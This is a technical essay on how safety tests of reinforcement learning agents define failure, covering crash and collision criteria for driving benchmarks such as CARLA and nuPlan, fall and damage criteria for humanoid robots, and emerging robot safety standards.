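A reward threshold is the right choice when the requirement concerns an amount that the return measures. If a warehouse robot has to deliver each parcel in under 200 seconds and loses one point per second, a threshold of −200 expresses the requirement exactly. The same goes for limits on energy or cost. Knox and colleagues suggest designing driving rewards in units of money, which would at least let people outside the project argue about whether a threshold is reasonable.

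In such cases the threshold comes from the requirement, so the tester can fix it before running anything. This matters because the share of runs with G ≤ τ rises with τ, and a tester who picks τ after looking at the returns can produce almost any failure rate. A threshold can also count slow runs as failures, and even many of these are little evidence of how often the agent crashes. Testers may still be tempted to use one because it tends to yield failures sooner than a crash event does, and ordinary random testing can miss rare catastrophic failures altogether, as Uesato and colleagues warn.

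Some tasks contain nothing that could count as a crash, so testers have to use a threshold instead. He and colleagues do this in the safety phase of their study. In Acrobot, the pendulum fails when its return drops below −100, meaning it took more than 100 steps to reach the target. In Mountain Car, the car fails when it runs out of time. Both rules are reasonable, but the study counts the results as safety failures, and these two tasks account for almost three quarters of all the safety failures it reports. Only the results for the two robots are relevant to falls.

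A reward threshold can also flag problems that nobody thought to list. If developers keep the reward unchanged and test each new version of an agent from the same starting points, they have good reason to watch any runs where the return falls sharply. The cause might be a harmless detour or a new habit of stopping in the middle of junctions. Here the threshold only selects runs for a person to inspect, so a poorly chosen value wastes time but doesn't mislabel anything. A run with a high return may still be unsafe.

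*AgentFuzz* (Li, Wan and Özbek, 2022) made a reward threshold the failure criterion of a general testing tool. According to Kang and colleagues, the tool generates varied starting states, adds up the reward in each episode and labels the episode as failed if the total is below a preset value. The threshold is presumably useful because any reinforcement learning task already supplies a reward, so the tester doesn't have to write a crash detector for each one. Kang and colleagues did not include AgentFuzz among the five tools they compared with random testing, so their results don't show how many of its failures would also be crashes.

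The most obvious objection to a collision test is that a parked car passes it. A tester can fix this without a reward threshold by also requiring the car to reach its destination by a deadline, so that a car that never moves has a functional fault. The arrival requirement also catches some agents that a threshold would pass. Knox and colleagues describe a common loophole in which an agent drives in circles, repeatedly collecting reward for progress without reaching its goal. This agent has a high return and hits nothing, but it fails the arrival requirement.

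For a driving agent, any claim about safety should be based on the collision test, and a tester who also cares about speed or cost should report that result separately. In the first table, two of the five highway runs ended in a collision, and two of the three safe runs were too slow to meet the threshold. A tester who reports only that four runs in five failed hides the difference between these problems, and making the car drive faster would fix only the slow runs.

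## Vehicles: deciding which collisions count

A collision test must specify which contacts count, and published tests make quite different choices. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, tested programs that follow another car along a simulated highway. They trained a second program to drive the car in front so that the follower would hit it. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tested cars in CARLA that had learned to drive by imitation. Pang and colleagues tested driving agents, a walking robot, ACAS Xu (a collision avoidance system for aircraft) and Cooperative Navigation, in which several agents have to reach a set of landmarks without touching each other.

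| Test | Setting | An episode fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | One car alone on a track (TORCS) | the car touches a wall |
| Pang and colleagues | City traffic (CARLA) | the car hits a vehicle or a building |
| Kang and colleagues | City traffic (CARLA) | the car collides, or hasn't reached its destination within 200 steps |
| *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* | City traffic (CARLA) | the car hits another car, or barely moves for at least the last 15 seconds before the time limit |
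| Kuutti and colleagues | Following one car on a highway | the follower hits the car in front within five minutes |
| Pang and colleagues | Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | the aircraft hits another aircraft |
| Pang and colleagues | Cooperating agents | two agents collide |

Three of these tests use CARLA, each with a different crash criterion. Kang and colleagues list MDPFuzz among the studies whose CARLA settings they follow, but their criterion includes a deadline and the one Pang and colleagues describe for MDPFuzz does not. The crash counts in the two papers therefore cover different events.

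### Which contacts count

A car on an empty race track can hit only walls, but a car in a city can also hit pedestrians, cyclists, parked cars, poles and kerbs. MDPFuzz counts collisions with vehicles and buildings, which is enough if the scenes contain nothing else that matters. If a tester used the same rule in scenes with pedestrians, hitting one would not count as a crash.

RoadRunner Scenario, a tool for building driving scenarios, has a broader rule. According to its maker, MathWorks, every new scenario includes collision as a fail condition by default. The tester can limit the condition to vehicles, characters such as pedestrians, or movable objects; otherwise the tool checks all three. Counting every contact and then removing exceptions seems safer than listing the forbidden contacts, because someone can review and dismiss a failure caused by a forgotten exception, but the test won't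 report a crash with an object missing from the list.

A collision also goes uncounted if the simulator fails to detect it. Tenable's *CVE 2024 33903*, an entry in a database of software flaws, reports that CARLA's collision sensor mishandles some situations involving pedestrians or bicycles in versions up to 0.9.15.2. Kang and colleagues used version 0.9.15, but the flaw may not have affected their results, because the starting situations they describe vary the positions of other vehicles and don't mention pedestrians. Before trusting a pedestrian collision rate of zero, a tester should deliberately drive a car into a simulated pedestrian and check that the sensor detects the collision.

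The tester must next choose whether to fail any contact or only contact above some speed. A speed threshold keeps a wing mirror that brushes a hedge from counting as a crash, but it needs a reliable measure of impact. Foretellix, which sells testing software for automated driving, documents a collision record with fields for the change in speed, the direction of the force and a severity grade. The software records the change in speed only for collisions between two vehicles and stores −1 km/h for all others. A test with the rule "fail if the change in speed exceeds 5 km/h" would therefore pass every collision with a pedestrian.

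It is easier to count every contact as a failure and publish the impact speed next to each result. Readers can then apply their own cut-off, including one based on likely injury.

A tester can also be stricter and fail a vehicle for coming too close. When one car follows another, a common measure of closeness is time headway, the gap divided by the follower's speed. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 15 metres behind another, has a headway of half a second. Kuutti and colleagues used headway to guide their search by giving the program in the front car more reward the closer the follower came, but they counted only contacts as collisions.

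Their results also show that an agent can look safer than another in mild tests without collisions, yet crash far more often in harder ones. They compared two followers, one trained by reinforcement learning and one by imitation. In earlier ten-hour tests with scripted manoeuvres, neither follower hit anything, and the other results suggested that the imitation-trained one was safer. Against the trained opponent, the imitation-trained follower crashed 11,227 times in 50,000 episodes, while the one trained by reinforcement learning crashed 16 times. These counts are not collision rates for ordinary traffic, because the opponent was learning to cause crashes.

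### A deadline in the criterion

With Kang and colleagues' 200-step deadline, a car can't pass the test by staying parked. But their 7.2% failure rate includes late arrivals as well as collisions, so the collision rate could be anywhere from 0 to 7.2%.

Counting collisions and late arrivals together as failures can also reverse a comparison between agents, such as the one between the agent Kang and colleagues test and the second agent they use to check their test cases. The second agent's failure rate is 2.5%. Suppose, with invented counts, that in 1,000 random configurations the tested agent collided 20 times and arrived late 52 times, while the second agent collided 25 times and was never late. The tested agent would have almost three times the second agent's failure rate but fewer collisions.

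The deadline is stricter when the route is longer or each step is shorter. At ten steps per second, the rate in Pang and colleagues' steering experiment, 200 steps last 20 seconds, so a car would have to average 27 km/h to finish a 150-metre route. If it waited ten seconds at a red light, it would have to average 54 km/h for the rest of the trip. The criterion does not fail a car for running the light, so a car that runs it could pass while one that waits misses the deadline.

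Kang and colleagues discard a case found by the testing tools if the second agent also fails it. This removes some of the unfair cases, including many with impossible deadlines. But a car that is merely slower than the second agent still counts as having crashed.

*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* handles the same problem more openly. It reports separate rates for collisions and for runs in which the car gets stuck, and adds them to form an error rate. It does so because more throttle makes the car get stuck less often but hit other cars more often. An agent that collides in 2% of runs and gets stuck in 8% has the same error rate as one that collides in 8% and gets stuck in 2%, but readers can tell them apart by the separate rates.

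A deadline also requires a definition of arrival. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, the car must come within two metres of its goal and be below a set speed, so driving past it at speed doesn't count. For a safety test, I would base the deadline on route length and stop the clock at red lights. Late arrivals should have their own label in the results.

### Red lights and the edge of the road

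A tester can also fail a car for running a red light or driving along the pavement, but the failure rate is then no longer a collision rate. Using separate criteria for collisions and traffic violations avoids this. Most benchmarks instead combine everything into one score, with a different penalty for each type of event.

The best-known example is the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving agents. The driving score for a route is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor between 0 and 1. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* starts the factor at 1 and multiplies it by a fixed number for each infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the latest version, adds up points for the infractions instead and calculates

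penalty factor = 1 / (1 + total points).

| Infraction | Multiplier in 2.0 | Points in 2.1 | Factor in 2.1 after one infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A single infraction carries almost the same penalty in both versions. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists kerbs, guardrails and poles as fixed objects, so a car that clips a kerb gets the same penalty as one that drives into a pole.

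Leaving the road has no fixed penalty, but the car gets no credit for the distance it drives off the road. If it completes the route with a tenth of the distance on the pavement and hits nobody, it scores 90. If it strays more than 30 metres from the assigned route, the run ends.

### One route, four runs

Four runs of the same route show how a multiplier can hide a collision. The comparison assumes that the car keeps pace with traffic whenever it is moving and commits only the listed infractions.

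| Run | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 | Collision test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the route, scrapes a guardrail | 65 | 62.5 | fail |
| Completes the route, hits a pedestrian | 50 | 50 | fail |
| Stops for good after 45% of the route, hits nothing | 45 | 45 | pass |
| Completes the route, runs three red lights, hits nothing | 34.3 | 45.5 | pass |

Both runs with a collision score higher than both runs without one, so no score threshold can fail the car that hits a pedestrian and pass the two that hit nothing. In version 2.0, running two red lights lowers the score more than hitting a pedestrian does, because the red lights multiply it by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5. A score of 50 may mean that the car hit a pedestrian or that it stopped halfway without touching anything.

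Averaging scores over routes hides collisions further. Suppose one agent completes ten routes but hits a pedestrian on one, while another completes all ten but runs a stop sign on three. The first averages 95 and the second 94, so the agent that hit someone ranks higher.

Testers can recover the collisions from the Leaderboard's results file, which lists each infraction by type, with separate entries for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects. They should use these entries rather than the file's summary fields. CARLA's own sample file has the status "Failed" for a car that left its route but hit nothing. It also gives a penalty factor of 0.8 for a run with one red light, although the published formulas give 0.70 and 0.71. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* uses the driving score but also counts collisions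 separately, as the most important safety failures. Anyone who bases a safety claim on this benchmark should also count collisions separately.

### Why CARLA changed the formula

Under version 2.0, agents could score higher by ending a run partway through, because every further infraction would shrink the whole score. CARLA reports that participants had learned to do this, and the organisers changed the formula in March 2025 to remove the advantage.

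Suppose a driving agent hits one vehicle in every tenth of the route. If it stops after two tenths, its score in version 2.0 is 20 × 0.6² = 7.2. If it completes the route, it has ten collisions and scores 100 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6. In version 2.1, stopping after two tenths gives 20 / (1 + 1.4) = 8.3, and completing the route gives 100 / (1 + 7) = 12.5.

The example is less extreme than it looks, since *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that the best agent in version 2.0 scored 6.8 out of 100. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes the same weakness, noting that if a car commits infractions at a constant rate, its score can fall as it completes more of the route. For long routes, the paper therefore reports a normalised score designed to avoid this effect.

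The new formula gives agents a reason to finish, but it also scores a run with ten collisions above one with two. This ranking is defensible as a measure of driving, because the car collides equally often per kilometre in both runs. However, it makes the score unsuitable as a failure criterion. CARLA also advises against comparing scores across the two versions, so a higher score than an older result may come from the formula alone.

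### Benchmarks with pass rates and gates

Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short CARLA routes, comes closer to a yes-or-no criterion. Besides a driving score, it reports a success rate, which *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) defines as the share of routes completed without any infraction. A route with a collision therefore fails, however good the rest of the driving was. But running a red light counts as much as hitting a pedestrian, and *PlanT 2.0* notes that the success rate ignores the severity of failures. The share of failed routes is thus an upper limit on the share with a collision, and may be far higher.

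Bench2Drive's driving score also depends on how testers treat slow driving. One set of rules multiplies the score by 0.70 for each slow-driving infraction. The other uses a separate efficiency measure for speed and has a looser time limit. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports that the driving model Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the first and 73.86 under the second. An eight-point difference between two agents could therefore come entirely from the rules on speed and time. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists several other time rules for the benchmark, including a factor of 0.70 for taking more than four minutes over a scenario and a separate infraction for standing idle for 180 seconds.

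Other benchmarks change individual penalties. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) explains that Longest6, another set of CARLA routes, sets the stop-sign multiplier to 1.0. Running a stop sign there doesn't lower the score. Researchers who report a driving score should therefore also report the penalties used to calculate it.

nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives, makes serious collisions much harder to hide. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes a score of this kind as

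score = gate × weighted average × 100.

The weighted average covers qualities such as progress and comfort. The gate is a product of factors for serious faults, so if any factor is 0, the whole score is 0. If the tested car is at fault, hitting a pedestrian or a moving vehicle sets the collision factor to 0, and hitting a traffic cone or another stationary object once sets it to 0.5. The run that scored 50 on the Leaderboard for hitting a pedestrian would score 0 here.

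The score is also 0 when a car leaves the drivable area or makes too little progress, so a parked car scores 0. A high score rules out a serious at-fault collision, but a score of 0 does not prove that one happened.

The factor for driving against the traffic shows how much can depend on a threshold. It is 1 if the car covers less than 2 metres in the wrong direction within one second, 0 if it covers more than 6 metres, and 0.5 in between. A car can therefore drive on the wrong side of the road at 7 km/h with no penalty, but at 22 km/h it loses its whole score.

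NAVSIM, a related benchmark, uses the same kind of gate but simulates only four seconds of driving. The other road users follow their recorded paths and can't brake for the tested car. In a newer version, the gate also covers running a red light. That version also cancels the penalty for a violation if the human driver in the recording committed the same one, such as briefly entering the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. This avoids penalizing sensible driving, but it assumes the human had a good reason for the violation.

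### Aircraft and cooperating agents

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft on how to avoid others nearby. The version that Pang and colleagues tested uses 45 neural networks to choose among options such as a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Pang and colleagues count a run as a failure if the aircraft collides with another, but a tester could instead fail any run in which the aircraft comes closer to another than a minimum distance d.

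A minimum separation makes sense in aviation, because two aircraft that pass 20 metres apart have probably avoided a collision only by luck. It also helps catch collisions that happen between the simulator's recorded positions. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at 250 metres per second each, and the simulator records their positions once a second. The distance between them changes by 500 metres between records. If they collide midway between two records, both records show them 250 metres apart, and a test for contact at the recorded positions misses the collision.

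A separation limit, d, just above 250 metres would catch it, and so would calculating the closest approach between records. Calculating the closest approach is better because the tester can then base d on a safety requirement instead of the simulator's step length. Raising d can only increase the failure rate or leave it unchanged, so the rate means little unless the tester also states d.

In Cooperative Navigation, trained models control all the agents, so any contact between two of them counts against the team, whichever agent caused it. The failure rate depends strongly on the number of agents, because three agents form 3 pairs that could collide and ten form 45. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of colliding in an episode, independently of the others, the team's failure rate would be about 0.3% with three agents and 4.4% with ten. Adding agents to the same space would probably also make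 each pair more likely to collide, so testers should compare failure rates only between teams of the same size in the same space.

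## Legged robots: deciding when the robot has fallen

A simple contact test can detect a car crash, but it would fail every run of a walking robot because the robot touches the ground at every step. Testers instead check how low the body is, how far it tilts, which part touches the ground or how hard it lands. The same run often counts as a fall under one of these rules but not under another.

### Height and tilt

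Besides their racing car, Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that only has to stand. An episode fails if its head drops below 0.7 m. MotrixLab's *3D Humanoid Robot*, a guide to training agents on a version of the same task, gives 1.3 to 1.5 m as the expected head height for a trained agent. The head therefore has to drop to about half its expected height before the episode fails, so the robot can stagger or crouch slightly without failing.

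A fair test also has to start from a pose in which the robot isn't already falling. Uesato and colleagues took their starting poses from another agent's successful runs and skipped the first ten seconds of each.

Gymnasium's *Humanoid* task, in which a robot has to walk forward as fast as possible, has a stricter height rule. The robot counts as "healthy" while the centre of its torso is between 1.0 and 2.0 m high. The torso starts at about 1.4 m, so a drop of just over 40 cm ends the episode. Rising above 2 m also ends it, even though the robot hasn't fallen. Users can change both limits or let the episode continue when the robot leaves the range, so a fall rate for this task means little unless the tester states the settings.

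Gymnasium measures the torso's height as its vertical coordinate in the simulator. This works on a flat floor, but if the humanoid walked down three 15 cm steps, its torso would drop by 45 cm and the rule would count a fall. On uneven ground, the tester has to measure height from the ground under the robot's feet.

A tilt rule can catch a toppling robot before its body gets low. *Mujoco* (2020), a set of programming notes, reproduces the code for Hopper, the one-legged robot that He and colleagues used in their tests. In that version, Hopper is healthy only while its body is at least 0.7 m high and tilts by no more than 0.2 radians (about 11.5°). The code also requires other state values to stay between −100 and 100, presumably to catch simulations that have gone wrong.

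Tilt rules can give wrong results on slopes. *UniReLo* (2026) describes a controller that makes a humanoid get up and walk on several kinds of terrain. On an incline, the robot stays tilted after standing up because its posture follows the ground. A robot standing securely on a slope could therefore count as fallen under a limit as tight as Hopper's, measured from the vertical.

### Contact and force

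A contact rule avoids having to choose a height. For BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot that crosses grassland, steps, pits and stumps, Pang and colleagues count a fall when the head touches the ground. The rule works whatever the height of the ground, but it doesn't count it as a crash when the walker drops to its knees or gets stuck in a pit.

*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter rule, under which a humanoid has fallen as soon as any part other than its feet touches the ground. The researchers applied it in 1,300 simulated trials with pushes, power cuts, obstacles and slips, to find which parts of a robot hit the ground hardest. The rule suits a robot that only walks, but it would also count a robot as fallen if it knelt to reach a low shelf or steadied itself with a hand on the floor.

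None of these rules measures how hard the robot lands. Gymnasium's Humanoid task calculates contact forces but uses them only in the reward. Large forces reduce the reward by at most 10 points per step, while staying healthy adds 5 points per step for up to 1,000 steps, so a hard landing that lasts one or two steps barely changes the return. In the previous version of the task, a bug kept this penalty at zero, so contact forces did not affect the reward.

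### Why an ending rule may not suit a safety test

Ending a training episode when the robot falls is useful for two reasons. A humanoid that can't yet get up would spend the rest of the episode on the floor, producing little useful data, and ending the episode also penalizes the fall. In training, a rule that is too strict does little harm. If it cuts off some safe crouches, the agent learns to walk more upright. In a safety test, the same rule would wrongly count those crouches as failures.

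The same fall may also end a run in one version of a task but not in another. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid* ends a run early if the torso leaves an acceptable range in the standard version, but not in the hard version. Counting early endings would therefore miss every fall in the hard version.

In other tasks, lying on the ground isn't a failure. In Gymnasium's *Humanoid Standup*, the humanoid starts on the floor and has to stand up, so every run would fail immediately under the walking task's height rule.

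In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to fall with less damage, using episodes that start when a fall is already unavoidable. If c were 1 for every fall, it would be 1 in all of these episodes, whether the robot landed harmlessly or was wrecked.

A more serious problem is that ending a run early can cut off the part a safety tester needs. When the torso of Gymnasium's humanoid drops below 1.0 m, it is still almost a metre above the floor. If the run ends there, the simulator never records the impact, and the tester cannot tell whether the robot would have caught itself. For a safety test, it is better to record when the robot leaves the healthy range and let the simulation continue for several seconds.

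### A crouch and a hard landing

Suppose a humanoid weighs 42 kg, stands with its head at 1.4 m and has lower legs 0.4 m long. The tester fails any run in which the head drops below 0.7 m.

The robot bends its knees and hips to pick up a box, then stands up again with it. The height rule counts this as a fall because the robot's head drops to 0.65 m, even though both feet stay flat on the floor as it bends.

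In another run, the leg motors cut out for a moment and the robot drops onto its knees with its trunk upright. Its head falls by the length of the lower legs, to 1.0 m, which is well above the limit. But if the legs offer no resistance, the body reaches the floor at √(2 × 9.8 × 0.4) = 2.8 metres per second. Stopping 42 kg from that speed in 20 milliseconds takes an average force of

42 × 2.8 / 0.02 = 5,880 N,

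which is about fourteen times the robot's weight. The height rule passes this run even if both knee joints break.

Other rules would classify these two runs differently. The table adds three runs and uses assumed limits of 60° for tilt and 3,000 N for force.

| Run | Head below 0.7 m | Tilt above 60° | Head touches ground | Any part except feet touches ground | Force above 3,000 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
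| Crouches to pick up a box | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Kneels down gently | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Drops hard onto its knees | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Rolls softly onto its back, head off the floor | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Topples stiffly onto its face | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |

If the robot has to stay on its feet, the rule that counts ground contact by any part except the feet correctly classifies the crouch and both falls to the floor. It doesn't distinguish a deliberate kneel from a collapse, so the tester also has to know which one happened. If the robot has to avoid damage, only the force rule distinguishes the two landings on the knees.

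In simulation, a force limit may count failures when a robot is simply walking. Meng and colleagues found that the simplified shapes simulators use for collisions can overlap where two body parts meet at a joint. The simulator then calculates enormous forces that no real robot would experience. The researchers ignored contacts between neighbouring parts and measured the load on the joint instead.

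### Whether the robot can get up

A fall matters less if the robot can get up and carry on. Researchers have trained several real humanoids to do this since early 2025, so testers can define a crash as "fell and could not get up". *HumanUP*, the system in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025), got a robot up from its back in 78.3% of trials and rolled it from its front onto its back in 98.3%. A robot that lands face down needs both stages, so it would get up about 77% of the time if the two stages fail independently.

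The result also depends on the ground. The manufacturer's controller worked on firm, flat concrete, but the robot's arms could get stuck between bumps on bricks and stone tiles, and the robot slipped on snow. A tester who used only a laboratory floor would have missed these failures.

*HiFAR* (2025) reports that another real robot got up in all 20 trials from its back and all 20 from its front. This is good evidence that the method works, but a method that fails 7% of the time would still succeed in all 40 trials about one time in twenty.

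Testers also have to define "got up". *ROOF* (2026) requires the robot to stand up within 20 seconds and then stay up for 3 seconds. Requiring the robot to stay up can change which method looks best. When *UniReLo* compared recovery methods on flat ground, HoST stood up fastest but later fell again. Only UniReLo and FIRM, the controller from *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), had no second fall before the test ended.

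The time limit also affects which recoveries count as failures. In 30 trials on a real robot, *ReLoco* (2026) measured average get-up times of 2.07 seconds from the back, 2.81 from the side and 3.04 from the front, all far below 20 seconds. With a 3-second limit, roughly half of the recoveries from the front would count as failures, while those from the back would still pass.

A robot that gets up reliably can fail when obstacles are in the way. *ROOF* tests simulated robots that have fallen under a plate. In one condition, the plate weighs 6 kg and can move up but not sideways, so the robot has to shift its own body to make room. In another, the plate moves freely and weighs up to 18 kg. These tests leave out external pushes and sensor noise, which would probably make recovery harder. A claim that a robot can get up should therefore specify the surface it lay on and any objects on top of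 it.

Some runs end before anyone can tell whether the robot would have got up. *ReLoco* sorts its hardware trials into those with no fall, those with a fall and recovery, and those in which the robot's hardware protection cut in after an impact. Keeping the last group separate makes sense for judging the controller, because the shutdown prevented it from acting, but the robot still failed to get up. Suppose, with invented counts, that a robot falls ten times, recovers nine times and shuts itself down once. Its recovery rate is 90% if the shutdown counts as a failure, and 100% if the shutdown is excluded to judge the controller alone.

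An even stricter criterion would require the robot to resume its task. *ReLoco* reports four hardware trials, one walking and three running, in which the robot fell, got up and resumed moving. These trials show that such recovery is possible, but four are far too few to estimate how often it fails.

### Whether the fall does damage

A robot may get up after a fall with a cracked shell, or be undamaged but unable to get up without help. Wang and colleagues show that the number of falls can differ widely from the number of times a robot is damaged. They covered a 42 kg humanoid with pads that are soft in normal use and stiffen on impact. Without the pads, the robot broke after one or two dynamic falls, with cracked housings, damaged circuit boards and jammed motors. With them, it fell and recovered more than thirty times without visible damage or loss of function.

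All of these runs count as falls under the researchers' own rule, so the fall rate would not reflect any benefit from the pads. The difference in damage is large enough to be convincing, although some of the researchers work for the company that makes the robot. The pads leave cameras and laser sensors exposed, so a sensor could still break in the next fall, even after thirty falls without damage.

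Damage can also build up over several falls. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly dropped single joints from one metre, unpadded joints consistently failed after around twenty drops, while padded ones still worked after more than forty. Testers who checked only whether a joint still worked would miss the damage from most of the drops that wore it out. On real hardware, testers therefore have to treat earlier falls as part of the initial condition or inspect the robot's parts between runs.

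In simulation, testers can measure the loads directly. Meng and colleagues compared four ways of responding to a fall in more than 5,000 simulated cases. In "damping mode", the motors resist movement but don't try to hold a pose. The table gives the average peak loads, and the last column covers sensitive parts such as the head and hands.

| Response to the fall | Peak joint torque (N·m) | Peak contact force (N) | Contact with protected parts |
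|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps trying to walk | 613 | 4,036 | 99% |
| Holds an upright pose | 402 | 3,132 | 82% |
| Damping mode | 304 | 3,138 | 56% |
| SafeFall | 132 | 1,279 | 0.7% |

SafeFall's headline reductions, 78.4% in torque and 68.3% in contact force, are relative to a robot that keeps trying to walk. Relative to damping mode, a more realistic alternative, the reductions are about 57% and 59%. On the real robot, SafeFall measured a different quantity, the peak impulse over 100 milliseconds, which was 22.1% lower than in damping mode. The protective movements clearly help, but the reduction on hardware is much smaller than the headline figures.

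Averages like these also don't give the share of falls that break something, which a damage criterion requires. Suppose a part breaks at 3,000 N. SafeFall's average peak force of 1,279 N is well below that, but the standard deviation is 1,008 N, so some falls may still exceed the limit. The tester can calculate the share only from the individual runs.

The choice of limit also matters for motors, and a tester should base it on what breaks the part, not on its rating for continuous use. SafeFall's average peak torque ratio is 2.47, meaning the most heavily loaded joint briefly experiences about two and a half times its rated torque. A criterion that fails any run above the rated torque would reject a typical SafeFall landing. Meng and colleagues consider the load safe because such motors can often withstand three to five times their rated torque for a short time.

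Researchers also disagree about which damage counts. Meng and colleagues train their robot with a penalty that weights impacts on the head and hands 1,000 times as heavily as those on the shins, and 2,000 times as heavily as those on the torso. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that people can sacrifice an arm to save their head because arms heal, whereas a commercial robot has to stop work for repair if any part breaks. The weighted penalty makes sense for training because it steers the robot towards landing on its sturdier parts. For a yes-or-no test, the better rule is to count a crash whenever any part breaks and report the repair cost separately.

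A damage test can also miss falls that the protective system causes. SafeFall checks the robot's movements 50 times a second and takes over when it predicts an unavoidable fall. The version that gives 0.41 seconds of warning misclassifies 0.06% of stable states as falls. At that rate, an hour of walking would produce about 108 false alarms, and each could make a stable robot fall.

The actual number of false alarms is probably much lower, since they tend to come in clusters and the estimate comes from simulated walks with deliberate disturbances. Controlled push tests on the real robot produced none, but a test that starts only once the robot is falling can't detect false alarms.

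Testers should report falls as well as damage. Suppose one robot falls in 1% of episodes and half of its falls cause damage, while another falls in 4% of episodes and a tenth of its falls cause damage. The second robot looks slightly safer because it is damaged in 0.4% of episodes, compared with 0.5% for the first. But it falls four times as often, which matters more if people are standing nearby.

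### Falls near people

Safety standards don't yet provide a fall criterion that testers can adopt. Many machines become safer when someone cuts the power, but a balancing robot may fall over. This kind of fall may be particularly hard, since letting the robot collapse with no motor torque produced the highest accelerations and joint forces of the responses compared in the FIRM experiments.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice about the original proposal, describes the gap in existing standards. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service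 robots doesn't apply to industrial settings.

ISO 25785-1 is still a committee draft under review. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade group A3, says that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028. She says it has to address new hazards, including falls after a loss of power. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version of the project that began in January 2026.

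ISO's public summary of the draft covers "all significant hazards" but doesn't define a fall or set a limit on impact force. The final text may not prescribe a way to detect falls either. According to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them.

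The standard will also apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. For such settings, ISO refers to standards such as ISO 13482, which covers service robots and sets requirements for physical contact with people. ISO lists a new edition of ISO 13482 as a final draft awaiting approval. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, slides from the standards organisation ASTM, Prather calls instability the number one safety concern for humanoids and notes that no current standard fully addresses it. He proposes that some organisations define how to measure stability while others set rules for how a robot should behave when it loses its balance.

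Experiments on protective falling offer only indirect evidence about injuries to people. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the robot's pads lowered the maximum pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals when it fell on its torso. When its arm struck a punching bag, the pads lowered the maximum pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. The pads should make a collision with a person less harmful, but neither test shows that it would be safe. A robot may also protect itself in ways that don't protect a bystander, for example by twisting to land on its sturdy torso.

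For now, a tester can mark out an area where people might stand and count any fall in which part of the robot enters it as a failure. A robot 1.4 m tall can reach about 1.4 m if it topples stiffly, and further with its arms stretched out. If it is running at 3 metres per second and takes 0.78 seconds to hit the ground, the average time for falls onto the front in *ReLoco*, it could travel another 2.3 m on the way down and reach someone standing more than 3.5 m ahead.

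## Tasks with no collision or fall to detect

In some tasks the agent has nothing to hit. A car stuck in a valley, for example, damages nothing by staying there. In other tasks the agent has to touch things to do its job, and a robot arm clearing a table touches almost everything on it. Testers of such tasks have to decide which states are harmful and which only mean the agent hasn't finished. Researchers disagree about this even for simple tasks, so a run can pass one published test and fail another.

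### Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) repeated the MDPFuzz experiments and added three standard tasks: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi. In Lunar Lander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. In Taxi, the agent drives a cab around an 18-by-13 grid, picks up a passenger and drops them off at their destination.

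| Task | An episode fails if | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | the pole's angle or the cart's position passes a set limit | 400 steps |
| Lunar Lander | the spacecraft crashes into the ground or leaves the visible area | 1,000 steps |
| Taxi | the agent takes an invalid action or the cab collides | 200 steps |

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) applies the same fault rules to Lunar Lander and Taxi. In Taxi, for example, driving into a wall is a collision, and trying to drop off a passenger when the cab is empty is an invalid action. With a real cab, the collision would mean repairs, but the invalid action would waste only a few seconds. A failure rate that counts both doesn't show how often the cab hits something.

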